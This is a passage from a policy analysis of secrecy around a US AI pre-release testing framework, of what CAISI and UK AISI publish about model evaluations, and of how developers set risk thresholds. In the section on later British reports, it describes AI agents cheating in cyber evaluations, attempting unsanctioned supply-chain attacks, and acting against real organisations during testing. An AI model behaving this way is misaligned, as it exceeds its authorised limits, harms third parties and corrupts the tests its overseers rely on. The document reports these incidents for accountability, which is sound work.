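ONCD answered for all four agencies by letter on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. The fullest public account of the letter is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. Such agreements usually commit an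 agency to search and respond by a certain date, not to release records it considers exempt, so the refusal may not have breached the agreement.

### What the index reveals

The letter came with a Vaughn index, which takes its name from a court case of 1973. Law & Crime describes such an index as a list of withheld documents, each with a description and the legal justification for keeping it back. Without one, a plaintiff would have to argue about records it knew nothing about. An entry typically gives the date, the length, the kind of document and its general subject, and stops short of the contents. As Bot Mutiny reports it, this index comes down to three kinds of record:

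| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The framework is seven pages long, which is too short to hold a set of hacking tasks and the instructions for running them. The test itself is presumably in other documents, although the framework could still include a threshold, since that would fit on one line.

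More than three quarters of the withheld pages concern who gets a model early. These 28 records, which are emails plus one letter from the Commerce Department, span twelve weeks. The earliest dates from the day before OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to its first partners and the government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5. Officials were therefore clearing trusted partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

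The government says it is withholding the messages because the partners' names derive from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. It seems that a developer sends in a list of customers and officials reply with the names they have cleared. This is more consistent with reports that officials approved GPT-5.6's early customers individually than with the idea that OpenAI merely told the government whom it had chosen. ONCD also seems to have run at least this part of the process, at a time when companies were complaining that nobody seemed to be in charge.

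The government pointed to a single record for the scheme's legal authority, the draft order, which predates the signed one by nine days. According to the index, the draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. Protect Democracy did not send a request to the Justice Department, so a fuller legal opinion could exist there without appearing in the index. Gizmodo has already published one unsigned draft, in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, but it is not known whether this is the same version. No record in the index is described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

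### The exemptions and how well they fit

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. The government claims it for the framework and the partner messages, and says disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

This is hard to reconcile with August's reporting. The Next Web wrote that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Protect Democracy's case relies partly on an official's remark to Axios that the administration would not broadcast things just because they were unclassified. The remark is weaker evidence than the complaint claims, because the official spoke of "things" in general and did not say outright that the framework was unclassified. The press may have drawn the wrong conclusion, or officials may have classified the document later. The 2009 executive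 order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a record, provided that a senior official takes part. Perhaps only some passages are classified, but then Exemption 1 would not cover the rest. If the whole text was already classified on 4 August, the company staff who read it that day would ordinarily have needed security clearances, and it isn't publicly known whether they had them.

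Exemption 3 covers records that another law requires the government to keep secret. Here that law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose approaching expiry Protect Democracy had given as a reason for speed. Broadly, the act encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats and defences by shielding them from liability and exempting what they share from FOIA. A customer list came from a company, though it is not obviously information about a threat. The government wrote the framework's rules itself, so the exemption looks like a poor fit for most of the framework. Protect Democracy also notes in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that the act does not specifically address AI.

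Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from an outside party. Of the exemptions claimed for the partner messages, this one fits best, because competitors would want to know which banks and power companies are getting a rival's most powerful model. But the messages also record government decisions. A customer's name is the developer's business information, while a count of the customers officials cleared or turned down would be information about how the government used its power.

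Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, advice from government lawyers and communications with the president. The draft order fits the exemption closely, because comparing it with the signed order would show where officials changed their minds, and the exemption exists to let them do that in private. The government has a weaker claim to withhold the framework. The protection for deliberations mostly covers advice given before a decision, and a White House official had called the framework complete. Officials had also shown it to outsiders. The protection for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents, so a lot may depend on which protection the government claims for the framework.

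A judge does not have to accept any of these claims. In a FOIA case the agency must justify its refusal, the court decides the question afresh, and the judge can read the disputed pages in private. But judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about harm to national security. Exemption 1 may therefore be the government's best chance of keeping the framework secret, even though it is the claim least consistent with what the press reported in August.

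### The arguments for and against secrecy

The administration has said little in public about how disclosure would do harm. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports the administration's position that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. The administration is presumably worried about foreign intelligence services. A service that knew exactly what makes a model "covered" would learn which abilities worry the government most. With the list of trusted partners, it would also know where else to try to steal or misuse a powerful model, and some partners will be easier to break into than OpenAI or Anthropic. The danger to partners is serious, but revealing the definition would probably do less harm because the executive order already states that the concern is hacking.

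Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the government should not publish anything that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an essay published by Homeland Security Newswire, he argues that narrow restrictions could prevent this. He sees no justification for hiding the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art", or the evaluation criteria. He adds that secrecy casts doubt on every outcome. People can suspect that the government cleared a model because the company has friends in the White House, or blocked it because of a grudge, and even officials who decided every case fairly would have no way to show it.

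Protect Democracy thinks there are particular grounds for suspicion here. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) accuses the administration of using regulatory power to set companies against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology. Justin Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press, is more cautious. The *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026), a sworn statement filed with the suit, says his outlet would like to investigate whether the scheme has favoured insiders or donors, but has no documents to check officials' statements against. He does not claim that there has been any favouritism. Nobody in the case has produced evidence of it, and the critics argue that an outsider currently could not find any.

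The other declarations describe harm to people who have to plan around the framework. Josh Becker, a California state senator, supported a bill under which independent bodies would check AI systems against safety standards if developers chose to take part. According to the *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026), legislators had to decide, without being allowed to read the federal rules, whether to follow them or depart from them. He contrasts this with his own legislature, which published every version of the bill. After consumer advocates objected to a liability provision, the legislature removed it and the advocates dropped their opposition. Because the framework is unpublished, only the companies that saw the draft can prompt such corrections.

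Two investors object to the secrecy on economic grounds. Tom Chavez, whose firm super{set} founds and funds startups, built data businesses while Europe and the United States were introducing strict privacy laws. In the *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026), he says those laws were burdensome, but anyone could read them, and whole companies grew up to help others comply. He argues that nobody can build a product to meet a rule they can't see, and that secrecy favours established companies because a young startup has no government-relations department to find out what the rules are. Griff Bohm of Juniper Ventures, which invests in companies that check the safety of AI systems, supports reviewing models before release. Protect Democracy quotes him as saying that investors can put a price on a burdensome regime as long as they know what it is.

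The most concrete account comes from Arthur Rothrock, whose company, Legion, makes drafting software for litigators. Legion was building with Fable 5 when it lost access to the model in June under the government's directive. In the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), he says he found out when his access stopped in the middle of a workday, and that he had four large projects under way. Legion sued, then dropped the case when the government withdrew the directive. Rothrock has since had to consider moving some of his few engineers off product work to build backups that run on other models. He says that whether this is prudent or wasteful depends on what the framework allows the government to do.

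These witnesses were not paid, but Protect Democracy chose them, and the investors and Rothrock would all benefit from clearer rules. None of them quantifies a loss caused by the framework's secrecy. Rothrock's injury came from an export-control directive issued under a different legal power, seven weeks before the framework was finished. Even after reading all seven pages, he might not know whether the Commerce Department could do the same thing again. The declarations are stronger evidence that people are making decisions without information they want than that having the information would change those decisions.

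Other civil society groups have pressed for the framework's release outside court. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wrote to the White House to ask for it. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law on these questions. The government seems unlikely to release that interpretation, since the only record on legal authority in the October index is a draft that it considers privileged.

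Congress has reacted less. TechRadar quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, accusing Trump of "completely failing to keep us safe from the dangers of AI", but in the quoted words he attacks the president's AI policy as a whole and does not ask for the text. The complaint says that Congress had not seen the rules of either programme. Legislators could have made renewal of the 2015 act conditional on seeing the terms, because, according to the complaint, a senior official had acknowledged that GOLD EAGLE would be in trouble without the act. Instead, on 8 August the Senate passed a stopgap funding bill that would extend the act to 11 December.

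### Which parts officials could release

FOIA requires an agency to release the parts of a document that officials can reasonably separate from the sensitive parts. ONCD says in its letter that nothing in the 60 pages can be separated, which is plausible for some layers of the evaluation standard but hard to believe for others.

The definition of a covered model looks easy to release. Axios published the gist of it in August, so foreign governments can already read it. Officials are not obliged to confirm a leak, but confirming it does less harm once the information is public. If the full definition is more specific and names, say, a particular kind of attack, officials could black out those words. They could redact the description of the threat in the same way. The phrase "criminals who attack hospitals" reveals little, but a sentence about an unrepaired weakness in hospital equipment should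 stay secret.

The test items, elicitation methods and scoring rule are part of the classified benchmark. Protect Democracy has not asked for them, and a seven-page document could hardly contain them in detail. Protecting the tests is therefore a poor reason to withhold this document.

The threshold is a harder case, and the critics disagree about it. Londoño wants the criteria published, which could well include the threshold, while Protect Democracy has explicitly left it out. If the framework states a number, officials could redact it and release the rest of the sentence. Some people also worry that developers would tune their models to a published threshold, but that objection is separate from national security.

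Most of the rules about what follows from a designation should be releasable too. The order has already made the 30-day period public, and knowing that the government keeps access logs would probably not help an attacker. The government has a stronger case for withholding the exact place where it stores a model. If the text states a consequence for a bad result, releasing that passage would give the public information that is in neither the order nor the leaks.

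The government has a good case for withholding the names of trusted partners, because a list of them would identify both customers and potential targets. It has a weaker case for withholding the criteria for becoming a partner. A rule that partners must operate critical infrastructure and be able to repair software flaws within two days, for example, would identify nobody, and it would let a company like Legion work out whether to apply. If the seven pages contain such a rule, disclosing it would probably help outsiders the most for the least risk.

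The government could reply that harmless fragments can reveal sensitive information when combined. This argument has some force for the emails, where a date, a developer's name and a number of customers might together identify a partner. It is much weaker for a definition or an eligibility rule.

Test results are outside the case because the narrowed request does not cover them. If Protect Democracy won everything it is still asking for, the public could read the framework but would not know how any model had performed or how close it had come to the threshold.

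## What the American and British testing institutes publish

CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain test models by agreement with developers, and both have published reports that name a model and give its scores. Neither can make a developer act on its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. This gap may explain some of the difference in what they publish.

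### The agreements

In April 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, agreed to test models jointly with its British counterpart, UK AISI. That August, it signed its first agreements with AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists two joint pre-deployment evaluations published in the first year after these agreements, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 in December.

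On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes testing before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. Developers often supply versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what it can do when it doesn't refuse. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. CAISI had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling those partnerships "ongoing". Transformer reports that later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the new agreements, and gave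 no explanation.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of this kind, some of them on unreleased models. It does not appear to have published a separate report on an American partner's model since the two joint reports of 2024. If those two count towards the total, the public has seen a full report on fewer than one evaluation in twenty.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI has written at much greater length about models whose developers never agreed to testing. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, and later one of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It covered DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, when it also assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 with UK AISI. All of these models were open-weight or about to become so, and anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission.

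CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages and discloses most of its method. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. The report names the agent software and the token budgets (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). It also describes each benchmark, including the private ones. For instance, one private set contains 30 openly malicious hacking requests, which the report does not reproduce. CAISI sent them first unaltered and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

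To turn many benchmarks into one measure of ability, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at hacking, biology and mathematics, which is only roughly true.

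On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested about two. CAISI's strongest evidence came from two test sets that the public cannot see. DeepSeek's model scored 44% on a private programming benchmark, against 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and 46% on a semi-private test of abstract reasoning, against 63%. The two models were almost level on a well-known public set of science questions, at 90% and 91%.

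The American government has an interest in finding that Chinese models lag, which could raise suspicion about CAISI's results, and CAISI has taken some precautions against this. It committed to its benchmarks for the DeepSeek evaluation before it had the results. In the GLM-5.2 tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions, which raised scores by 5 to 10%, and it reported that the model resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. Outsiders can also check the results by rerunning the public benchmarks on the same downloadable model, which they cannot do when a government tests an unreleased one.

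### What CAISI reveals about American models

The reports on Chinese models also contain a good deal about American ones. For comparison, the GLM-5.2 assessment gives scores on nine benchmarks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview captured 57% of the flags, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI ran the American models in these tests with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off. The public cannot use those versions, so the scores probably depend on the access developers grant under their agreements.

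CAISI therefore publishes more about models whose makers did not take part, although the gap is narrower than the titles of its reports suggest. All the models in the GLM-5.2 assessment went through much the same tests, and readers can see the method equally well for each. But only the Chinese model gets a written verdict, a comparison with its developer's claims and a discussion of its weaknesses, while the American models' results appear only in a table and a bar chart. The safeguard tests also leave out Mythos Preview, the strongest of the American models on ExploitBench.

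UK AISI and CAISI's joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is less open about the American models. It compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" on a simulated network attack, but the institutes don't name those models in the text or explain the omission. They also put GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at 24%, up from the 21.4% CAISI reported earlier in July, and don't explain the change. The difference is only 2.6 points, but that is about a third of the eight-point lead the report gives Kimi K3 over GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark.

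CAISI may emphasize Chinese models for several reasons. A downloaded model involves no trade secrets, and its maker has no agreement with CAISI that could limit publication. CAISI's mission, set out on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes assessing the systems of "adversaries". But the mission covers American systems too, so it cannot by itself explain why separate reports on them stopped. The page uses the unit's new name, presumably adopted because Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

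### UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The British institute still publishes reports that name American developers' models. Its most detailed recent report covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. UK AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

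UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expects that a higher limit would have improved the results. In a separate set of shorter hacking exercises, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

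In UK AISI's attack simulation, the network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. It cannot say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. The institute cautions that this failure is weak evidence of how well the model can attack such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

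UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of the same model, which the institute tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Because UK AISI published the number of attempts, anyone can check whether the improvement from three successes to six could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes fell by chance among their twenty attempts, the older version would get three or fewer about 18% of the time. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 37% of the time. Taken alone, the doubling is weak evidence that the newer version was better. The Cooling Tower result is more persuasive because no model had completed that simulation before.

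In its April post, the institute did not say which version of the model it had tested, which caused some confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that Anthropic had an early internal version and a much stronger one, which it gave to its first outside users in April. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5, and they were right about the early version. UK AISI clarified the difference in May and added that its estimates can change with a later version of the same model, even without a new release.

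The May post also shows that making results comparable can make them less accurate. UK AISI measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. To compare models over several years, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the limit in the network simulations, and it acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do. Without the limit, those models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a figure. In February it estimated that the task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, but it gives several reasons to doubt the estimate. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of all tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

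UK AISI does not publish all of its method. The two posts contain no prompts or transcripts, and they do not list the individual tasks in the shorter exercises. They also do not specify which of Anthropic's safeguards were active or the terms on which the company provided the model.

The results the institute does publish have proved useful for later comparisons. In July, it and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed it once in ten attempts. Opus 4.6, a model from February, had got about as far with the same token limit in the April report. Readers can infer a lag of roughly five months on this one test, although neither institute states it.

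### Later British reports

UK AISI's later reports increasingly cover what models do without permission. On 28 September 2026 the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This finding gives the public something specific to ask OpenAI about, which Altman's description of the American review as "productive" does not.

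In July the institute had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. This affects how much readers can trust any score from such a test, including the institute's own.

UK AISI also published an account of a serious failure in its own testing. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber evaluation. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says that AI agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. It published a technical report, then an update on its security changes, and in October an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. Few things either institute has done contribute more to accountability, because a government tester gave outsiders the evidence to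 criticise it.

The British record also has gaps. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. As of late October, UK AISI's list of posts included no report devoted to GPT-5.6 or Fable 5. In these cases, the public learned of the institute's findings from the companies whose models it had tested. UK AISI does not publish a count of its evaluations that would show how often this happens.

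### Who decides on publication

The White House has had at least some control over what the American institute, CAISI, publishes. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the June executive order.

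Senator Ted Budd responded on 26 June by writing to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) supports the NSA's new role in testing but asks them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and businesses. He gives the most detail on the benefit of publicizing the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models. He also reads the executive order as letting the Director of the NSA decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the order does not clearly establish this.

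The pause either ended quickly or never covered foreign models. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but includes a stock-market value from 17 July, so CAISI must have revised or released it after that date. The Kimi K3 report followed on 23 July. Both concern Chinese models, so neither shows whether CAISI was again free to publish a report on an American one.

Budd was probably right to write to the White House rather than the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the unit around April. By 12 October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating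 with the Commerce Department. If the plan goes ahead, people close to the president's AI policy will have a more direct say over the unit's work, and probably over what it publishes.

It is less clear who decides in Britain. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, but the institute does not explain in its reports who approves them.

In their announcements, neither institute specifies what a developer may ask to have removed from a report. A developer could reasonably object to disclosing a trade secret or a weakness it has not yet fixed, but would have a much weaker case for removing an embarrassing score. When a result is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the institute never ran the test, the developer objected, or an official intervened. Outsiders could tell if each report included one line stating who reviewed it and what kind of material they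 had removed, without revealing the material itself.

### Guidance on reporting

CAISI has also tried to improve how others report test results. Its draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, deals with automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model questions or tasks and scores the answers. Its three parts cover choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST hopes that better reports will help people who buy AI systems as well as engineers. The practices are voluntary. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026.

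According to NIST's *New Report*, a companion document on statistics, common ways of reporting benchmarks can rest on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance, or fail to measure uncertainty properly. The Mythos Preview result illustrates the confusion over performance. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60% for its success rate. That interval covers only chance variation across repeated attempts on one network. It doesn't measure how the rate would change on a different network, which a company worried about its own systems would want to know. The remedy is to state whether the reported performance is for one network or across networks, and to test on more networks.

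CAISI follows much of this advice in its GLM-5.2 assessment. It gives error margins, states its statistical assumptions and marks a figure it estimated from a partial run. UK AISI reports attempts and token limits, and explains in words which conclusions its results don't support.

NAAIMES (2026), the international network's guidance for evaluators, gives the least guidance on the tests that matter most. It leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards and agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, as in the 32-step network attack. Many of its practices still apply to agentic evaluations, and it refers readers to the NIST draft and other sources for the rest. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so an institute could follow it fully without telling readers what score would be worrying. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government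 department ISED, proposes broader principles for all evaluators and accepts that companies, governments and independent researchers will disclose different things because their positions and interests differ.

### No pass mark and no certificate

Set against the layers of an evaluation standard, the two institutes' fullest recent reports have the same gaps:

| Layer | UK AISI on Mythos Preview | CAISI on GLM-5.2 |
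|---|---|---|
| Models covered | No rule for choosing models | No rule for choosing models |
| Threat considered | An attacker with access to a small, weakly defended network | Misuse through prompts; hijacking of agents |
| Test items | Networks in outline; no list of shorter tasks | Public sets named; private sets described |
| Elicitation and harness | Attempts and token limits; no prompts | Agent software, settings and budgets |
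| Scoring rule | Steps completed and full solutions | A metric for each benchmark |
| Threshold | None | None |
| Decision that follows | None | None |
| Who took part | The institute; terms of Anthropic's access not given | CAISI, without the developer |
| Results | Success rates and average steps | Scores with error margins |

In these reports, neither institute states a score at which a model would be too dangerous to release, or says what should happen if a model reached it. In the Mythos Preview report, UK AISI urges potential victims to install security updates, control access and keep logs, but makes no recommendation to Anthropic.

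UK AISI defines its role as evaluating and understanding what models can do, and revealing possible risks before they reach the public. CAISI's mission is to run unclassified evaluations, help write voluntary standards and serve as the industry's main contact in government. Neither institute describes its job as certifying models, and neither has the legal power to approve or forbid a release.

A test can prove that a model is able to do something, since one complete attack on a simulated network is enough. A failure is weaker evidence that the model can't, because better elicitation might have produced a success. CAISI therefore calls its safeguard results for open-weight models a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. Reassuring results can also stop holding quickly. If UK AISI had certified in April that Mythos Preview could not complete the Cooling Tower simulation, the certificate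 would have been out of date by May, because a newer version of the same model had completed it.

These are good reasons not to call a model safe, but they do not explain why there is no threshold for danger. An institute could say which results would worry it without promising that lower results were harmless. Choosing the threshold would be difficult, though, because the models that exceed it depend on the benchmark. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview would exceed a 50% threshold on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 would not. Both would exceed a 60% threshold on CTF-Archive, CAISI's set of 285 hacking challenges, with scores of 66% and 71%. Two officials who each set a sensible threshold for "advanced cyber capabilities" could therefore disagree about whether GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and keeping the benchmark secret would hide the disagreement.

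A threshold might eventually become unavoidable in government purchasing, because a buyer has to accept or reject a product and a losing bidder will want to know what score it needed. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement.

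## Developers' own thresholds and the problem of comparing them

The American and British institutes publish scores but no pass mark, while the large AI developers set their own thresholds. Each developer publishes a frontier safety framework, which describes the abilities it would treat as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. When a developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, a report that includes safety test results and the developer's view of which thresholds the model has reached. These documents are hard for a customer or legislator to compare to see whose model is more dangerous, because developers define similar thresholds differently and seldom state what score would count as reaching one.

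### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, while a Critical model opens a new one. Severe harm here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels". The previous version, from September 2025, which the Google rows below follow, defined these as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route.

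| Level | Ability that counts | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Helps people with a basic technical background create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Puts safeguards in place before release; secures the model |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons of catastrophic potential, and deploy them | Keeps its existing protections at least as strong |
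| Google DeepMind, biology and chemistry | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Applies mitigations and a recommended security level |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a regulated or new biological threat without human help | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
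| Anthropic CB-2 | Replaces a world-leading specialist for a well-funded team that designs and deploys a new weapon | Extends protections of the same strength to more uses |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Puts safeguards in place before release and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
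| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Applies mitigations and a recommended security level |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | No threshold | None set out for hacking |

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold both concern people with modest training and weapons that already exist, but a model could cross one without crossing the other. A model that helps a chemistry graduate make a known poison, but is no use for dispersing it, meets OpenAI's definition, which requires only that the novice can create the threat. It probably doesn't meet Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment. A model that helped someone obtain a finished weapon and use it could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

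The two companies also differ over what they compare the help with. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the first version of ChatGPT. Anthropic names no baseline for CB-1, and for CB-2 it gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The choice of baseline can decide the result. In an invented example, a small group has a 1% chance of making a dangerous agent with the tools of 2021, 4% with the AI models of 2023, and 5% with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as in 2021 but only 1.25 times as likely as in 2023. An evaluator could correctly call the help "significant" compared with 2021 and negligible compared with 2023.

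The higher levels diverge further. A model that ran an automated laboratory and produced a known, regulated pathogen without human help would reach OpenAI's Critical level but not Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns new weapons. Anthropic describes a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes and that, without the model, would have to recruit one of a few hundred specialists. The weapon must be able to cause consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. OpenAI's example is a new pathogen as dangerous as those in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

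The thresholds differ more in their consequences than in their definitions. OpenAI promises to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. When a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to cover a wider set of uses with protections at least as strong as its current ones, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect such models against theft by well-resourced attackers, but does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

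Developers have reported models at both of the lower levels. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biological risk in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports that the model has likely crossed CB-1, partly because it gives specific, usable information that saves even experts a lot of time. CB-1 concerns people with undergraduate degrees, so time saved by experts is only indirect evidence that a model has crossed it. It may well be good evidence, since a model that helps experts can probably help students too, but students might still fail at the laboratory work. These reports do not establish which of the two models is more dangerous.

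### Hacking

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. It covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The company has still restricted access to its models that are best at hacking, as the limited release of Mythos 5 showed, and it says the policy is only one part of its approach to safety. But because it has no published rule on hacking, outsiders can hold it only to what it promised for a particular release.

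OpenAI has used its cyber levels all year. Its models improved quickly on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Axios reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI then planned as though every new model could reach the High level, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

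OpenAI had a model that met its definition of the Critical level less than seventeen months after publishing it, although the level looked remote when OpenAI wrote it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's notes on the 2025 text, calls the Critical threshold "extremely high" and the High threshold vague. The notes also point out that a model might help human hackers enormously before it automated anything, and that a definition based on automation could miss this.

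OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation. The evidence was as follows:

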